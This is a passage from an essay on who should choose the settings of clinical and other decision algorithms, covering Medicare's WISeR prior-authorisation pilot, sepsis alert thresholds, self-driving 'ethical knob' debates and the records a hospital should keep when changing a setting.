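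Nonalgorithmic cites EFF's lawsuit as the source of the Texas approval rates, which were 62% at first and 84% after human review, but the *Washington Post* had already published them. EFF's complaint cited the newspaper, according to AASM, a sleep medicine association.

Cohere Health, the Texas contractor, uses a system that cannot automatically refuse a request, according to the Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*. Those rates therefore do not mean that the software refused 38% of requests. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn what to send, so some of the requests that went to a person may have lacked paperwork.

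Private Medicare plans fully or partly approved more than 92% of requests in 2024, so the final refusal rate in Texas was about twice theirs. WISeR covers only treatments that Medicare suspects are often wasteful, which could explain the gap. It is harder to explain why Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, since the national programme was supposed to be the same in every state. Washington's doctors may have sent weaker requests, or Virtix may have been stricter. Medicare can't tell which without testing every contractor on the same requests.

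### A knob in every car

Philosophers and lawyers have argued about who should choose such settings in self-driving cars. If a crash is unavoidable, the car may have to put either its passengers or other people at greater risk. In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed letting the passenger decide in advance. The knob would run from favouring other people to favouring the passengers, with everyone counted equally in the middle. The manufacturer would have to make the car follow the choice, but the choice and the burden of making it would be the passenger's.

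Letting passengers choose a car's ethics settings respects their moral views and prevents a manufacturer from quietly settling a life-and-death question for millions of people. But Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had already argued against personal ethics settings in general in *Autonomous Cars*, published online in 2016. They thought letting people choose would probably leave everyone worse off, and they wanted one mandatory setting that minimises overall harm.

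Their argument relies on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Suppose a driver's yearly risk of death is 4 in a million when all cars are impartial. A selfish setting lowers the owner's risk by 1 in a million, but if all the other drivers choose it, their cars add 3 in a million to that risk. The table gives one driver's risk, in deaths per million.

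| This driver's setting | Others choose impartial | Others choose selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 4 | 7 |
| Selfish | 3 | 6 |

Each driver is safer with the selfish setting, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, they all face a risk of 6 instead of 4. A law that requires the impartial setting makes each of them safer, including those who would have chosen the selfish one.

If a decision tool ranks patients for intensive care beds and lets each doctor raise the weight on urgency for her own patients, the patients of any doctor who leaves it alone will move down the list. Once all the doctors have raised it, the order may be much as it was before, but the scores will no longer show who is sickest. This problem doesn't arise when a patient chooses between a longer life and a more comfortable one, because her choice doesn't put anyone else at risk.

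Gogoll and Müller's argument is also weaker when people can predict whether a rule will help or harm them. A driver is a pedestrian on other days, so the impartial setting protects everyone at some point. A 30-year-old who needs a liver gets no such protection from a score that counts only the next five years. She could have good reason to reject a mandatory setting even if it reduced deaths overall.

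### The doctor, the hospital or the state

The best argument for letting individual professionals decide is that they know things the software doesn't. In intensive care, they are right to dismiss most drug interaction alerts. A doctor may know that a patient will take two drugs together for only an hour, under constant observation. But this knowledge has limits, since 14 in every 100 alerts are wrongly dismissed. A doctor who permanently silences an alert also makes that decision for patients she has not met.

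Many professionals may not want responsibility for the settings. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. It found that the clinicians largely left trust and accountability to institutions, and had little legal or organisational support for dealing with a tool's errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that letting each doctor change the settings could expose them to more blame without giving them much more help.

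A hospital is better placed than a single doctor to choose a threshold because it knows how many alerts its staff can answer. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends that the choice reflect beds and staffing as well as the model's accuracy. A hospital can also apply one policy to every shift and look at hundreds of cases together, which no doctor can do alone.

A hospital knows its own staffing, but it also has a conflict of interest in setting the alert threshold. If it has too few nurses, it can raise the threshold until they can cope, and the alerts will then seem to be under control. The shortage harms the patients who no longer trigger an alert. Raising the threshold may be the best the hospital can do this month, but its managers also save money by leaving it high.

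A public authority can stop hospitals from lowering their standards to compete, and it can ban payments like the ones Practice Fusion took. Citizens also have ways to hold it to account that they don't have with a software company. It is worse at choosing exact numbers, as the sepsis scores show. If it chooses badly, every hospital makes the same mistake, and correcting it can take years.

Public authorities also have their own interests. Medicare pays for the treatments that WISeR's contractors review, so it saves money when they refuse one. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the contractors. It also found that Medicare should have sent the plan to Congress before it took effect. A contractor can therefore end up controlling a setting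 that officially belongs to the state, even though the contractor's income depends on that setting.

### Legal limits with local choices

A sensible compromise is for the law to set limits and for organisations to choose within them. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics as a service* that very flexible ethical tools let companies pick whichever interpretation suits them, while very strict ones ignore frequent disagreement about what an ethical principle requires in a particular place.

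For a sepsis alert, a health authority could require every hospital to catch at least 60% of cases and let each hospital choose the score that triggers an alert. Michigan would then have to set its threshold at 14 or lower, and Emory at 37 or lower. This is a better common standard than a fixed score because patients care whether staff notice their sepsis, not what score the software gave. The authority would need to consider that Michigan's staff would check more than twice as many false alarms per true case as Oregon's. It might let a hospital miss the target if the hospital published its reasons and a plan to improve.

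No one who profits from a prescription should ever help decide when doctors see a prompt to write it, and no reviewer's pay should ever rise with the number of requests they refuse. These rules matter more than which part of the organisation controls the settings. Even if a well-run committee chose a hospital's alerts, the hospital could still mislead its doctors if committee members took money from a drug company.

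Within the limits, individual doctors can still depart from the setting for a particular patient, as long as they record why.

The people affected by a setting need a say as well. The ethical knob gives a choice to the passenger but none to the pedestrian, and a hospital committee of doctors and managers can also leave out people its decisions affect. In *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, Lozano (2026) argues that accurate descriptions of how people make moral judgements cannot make a clinical tool legitimate. He draws on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel, Jürgen Habermas and Adela Cortina, who hold that ethical rules must withstand open discussion among the people they affect. He therefore wants the people with a stake in a clinical tool to help shape it.

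A hospital can't hold a public debate about every alert, and some patients arrive unconscious, so it could invite a few former patients and nurses to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional case caught. Statisticians could then convert their answer into a score. Patients also need a quick way to object after a decision. Edgerly was able to appeal, but he was in pain throughout the process. Complaints should also reach the person who controls the setting, because together they can reveal a pattern that no individual appeal would show. Complaints from doctors and hospitals were one reason Medicare questioned Virtix's refusals.

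### What each change should leave on record

Anyone who changes a setting that affects patients should leave enough information for someone else to check the decision. Suppose a hospital wants to raise its sepsis threshold from 25 to 30. A short record, with invented figures, could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the sepsis team |
| Reason | Nurses on two wards cannot answer all the alerts within 15 minutes |
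| Test on 10,000 past patients | Alerts fall from 1,400 to 1,000; missed cases rise from 120 to 150 |
| Payments from interested companies | None |
| Log | Version number, date of change, alerts and responses |
| Review date | Six months after the change |

In the test, the change removes 400 alerts, of which 30 were correct, so it spares staff 370 needless checks but misses 30 more cases. Staff avoid about 12 needless checks for each extra case missed. The change makes sense only if the hospital thinks catching one more case is worth fewer than about 12 needless checks. A committee that would have readily agreed to "reduce alert fatigue" might reject the change after seeing this figure.

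Most of the evidence for these controls is indirect. Morley and colleagues noted in 2021 that little evidence showed that tools for putting ethical principles into practice made algorithms easier to govern. But the cases above show what can go wrong without such controls, and sometimes what the controls reveal.

A named owner matters because a test can find a fault that nobody is responsible for fixing, which is one of Morley and colleagues' criticisms of existing tools. WISeR had a related problem. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, told Medicare that its software was not ready, partly because of unclear governance and changing requirements. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software worked. This was generous to patients, but it was a major policy change caused by a missed deadline.

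Written reasons are useful mainly because some reasons are hard to admit in writing. Practice Fusion could hardly have told doctors that it had added the pain alert to sell more opioids. It might have lied, so the record also needs to list payments, and someone independent should check it.

Finding a problem by testing on past cases is safer than discovering it on the wards. Tufts ran its sepsis model in the background, where clinicians could not see the scores, which let Tuttle and colleagues find the possible harm from muting before it affected anyone. But staff may respond differently once alerts appear, so a hospital should also compare the results before and after a change, or introduce it on different wards at different times, as the Dutch trial did with its nine units.

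A log can show which setting to change. In the teaching hospital's records, one drug pairing caused half of the alerts, which doctors may have suspected but could not have counted from memory. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* used similar records to propose making 14 refinements and switching off four alerts, which it estimated would remove 32% of irrelevant alerts. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to also log how long each human review takes. If clinicians confirm a tool's output in a few seconds, they may be approving it with little scrutiny.

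These controls take time, and staff will avoid them if changing the wording needs the same paperwork as changing a threshold. In an emergency, such as a sudden wave of infections, the owner should be able to change a threshold at once and complete the record afterwards. The change should expire unless someone renews it, as the American transplant board's emergency lung policy will after twelve months.

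A review date is also useful when nobody has proposed a change. Epic released its current sepsis model in 2022. Wong and colleagues found that it did better than the original at every threshold in all four health systems they studied. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the original in August 2025, according to Epic. Some may have had good reasons to keep it, but a fixed review date would have required someone to state them.
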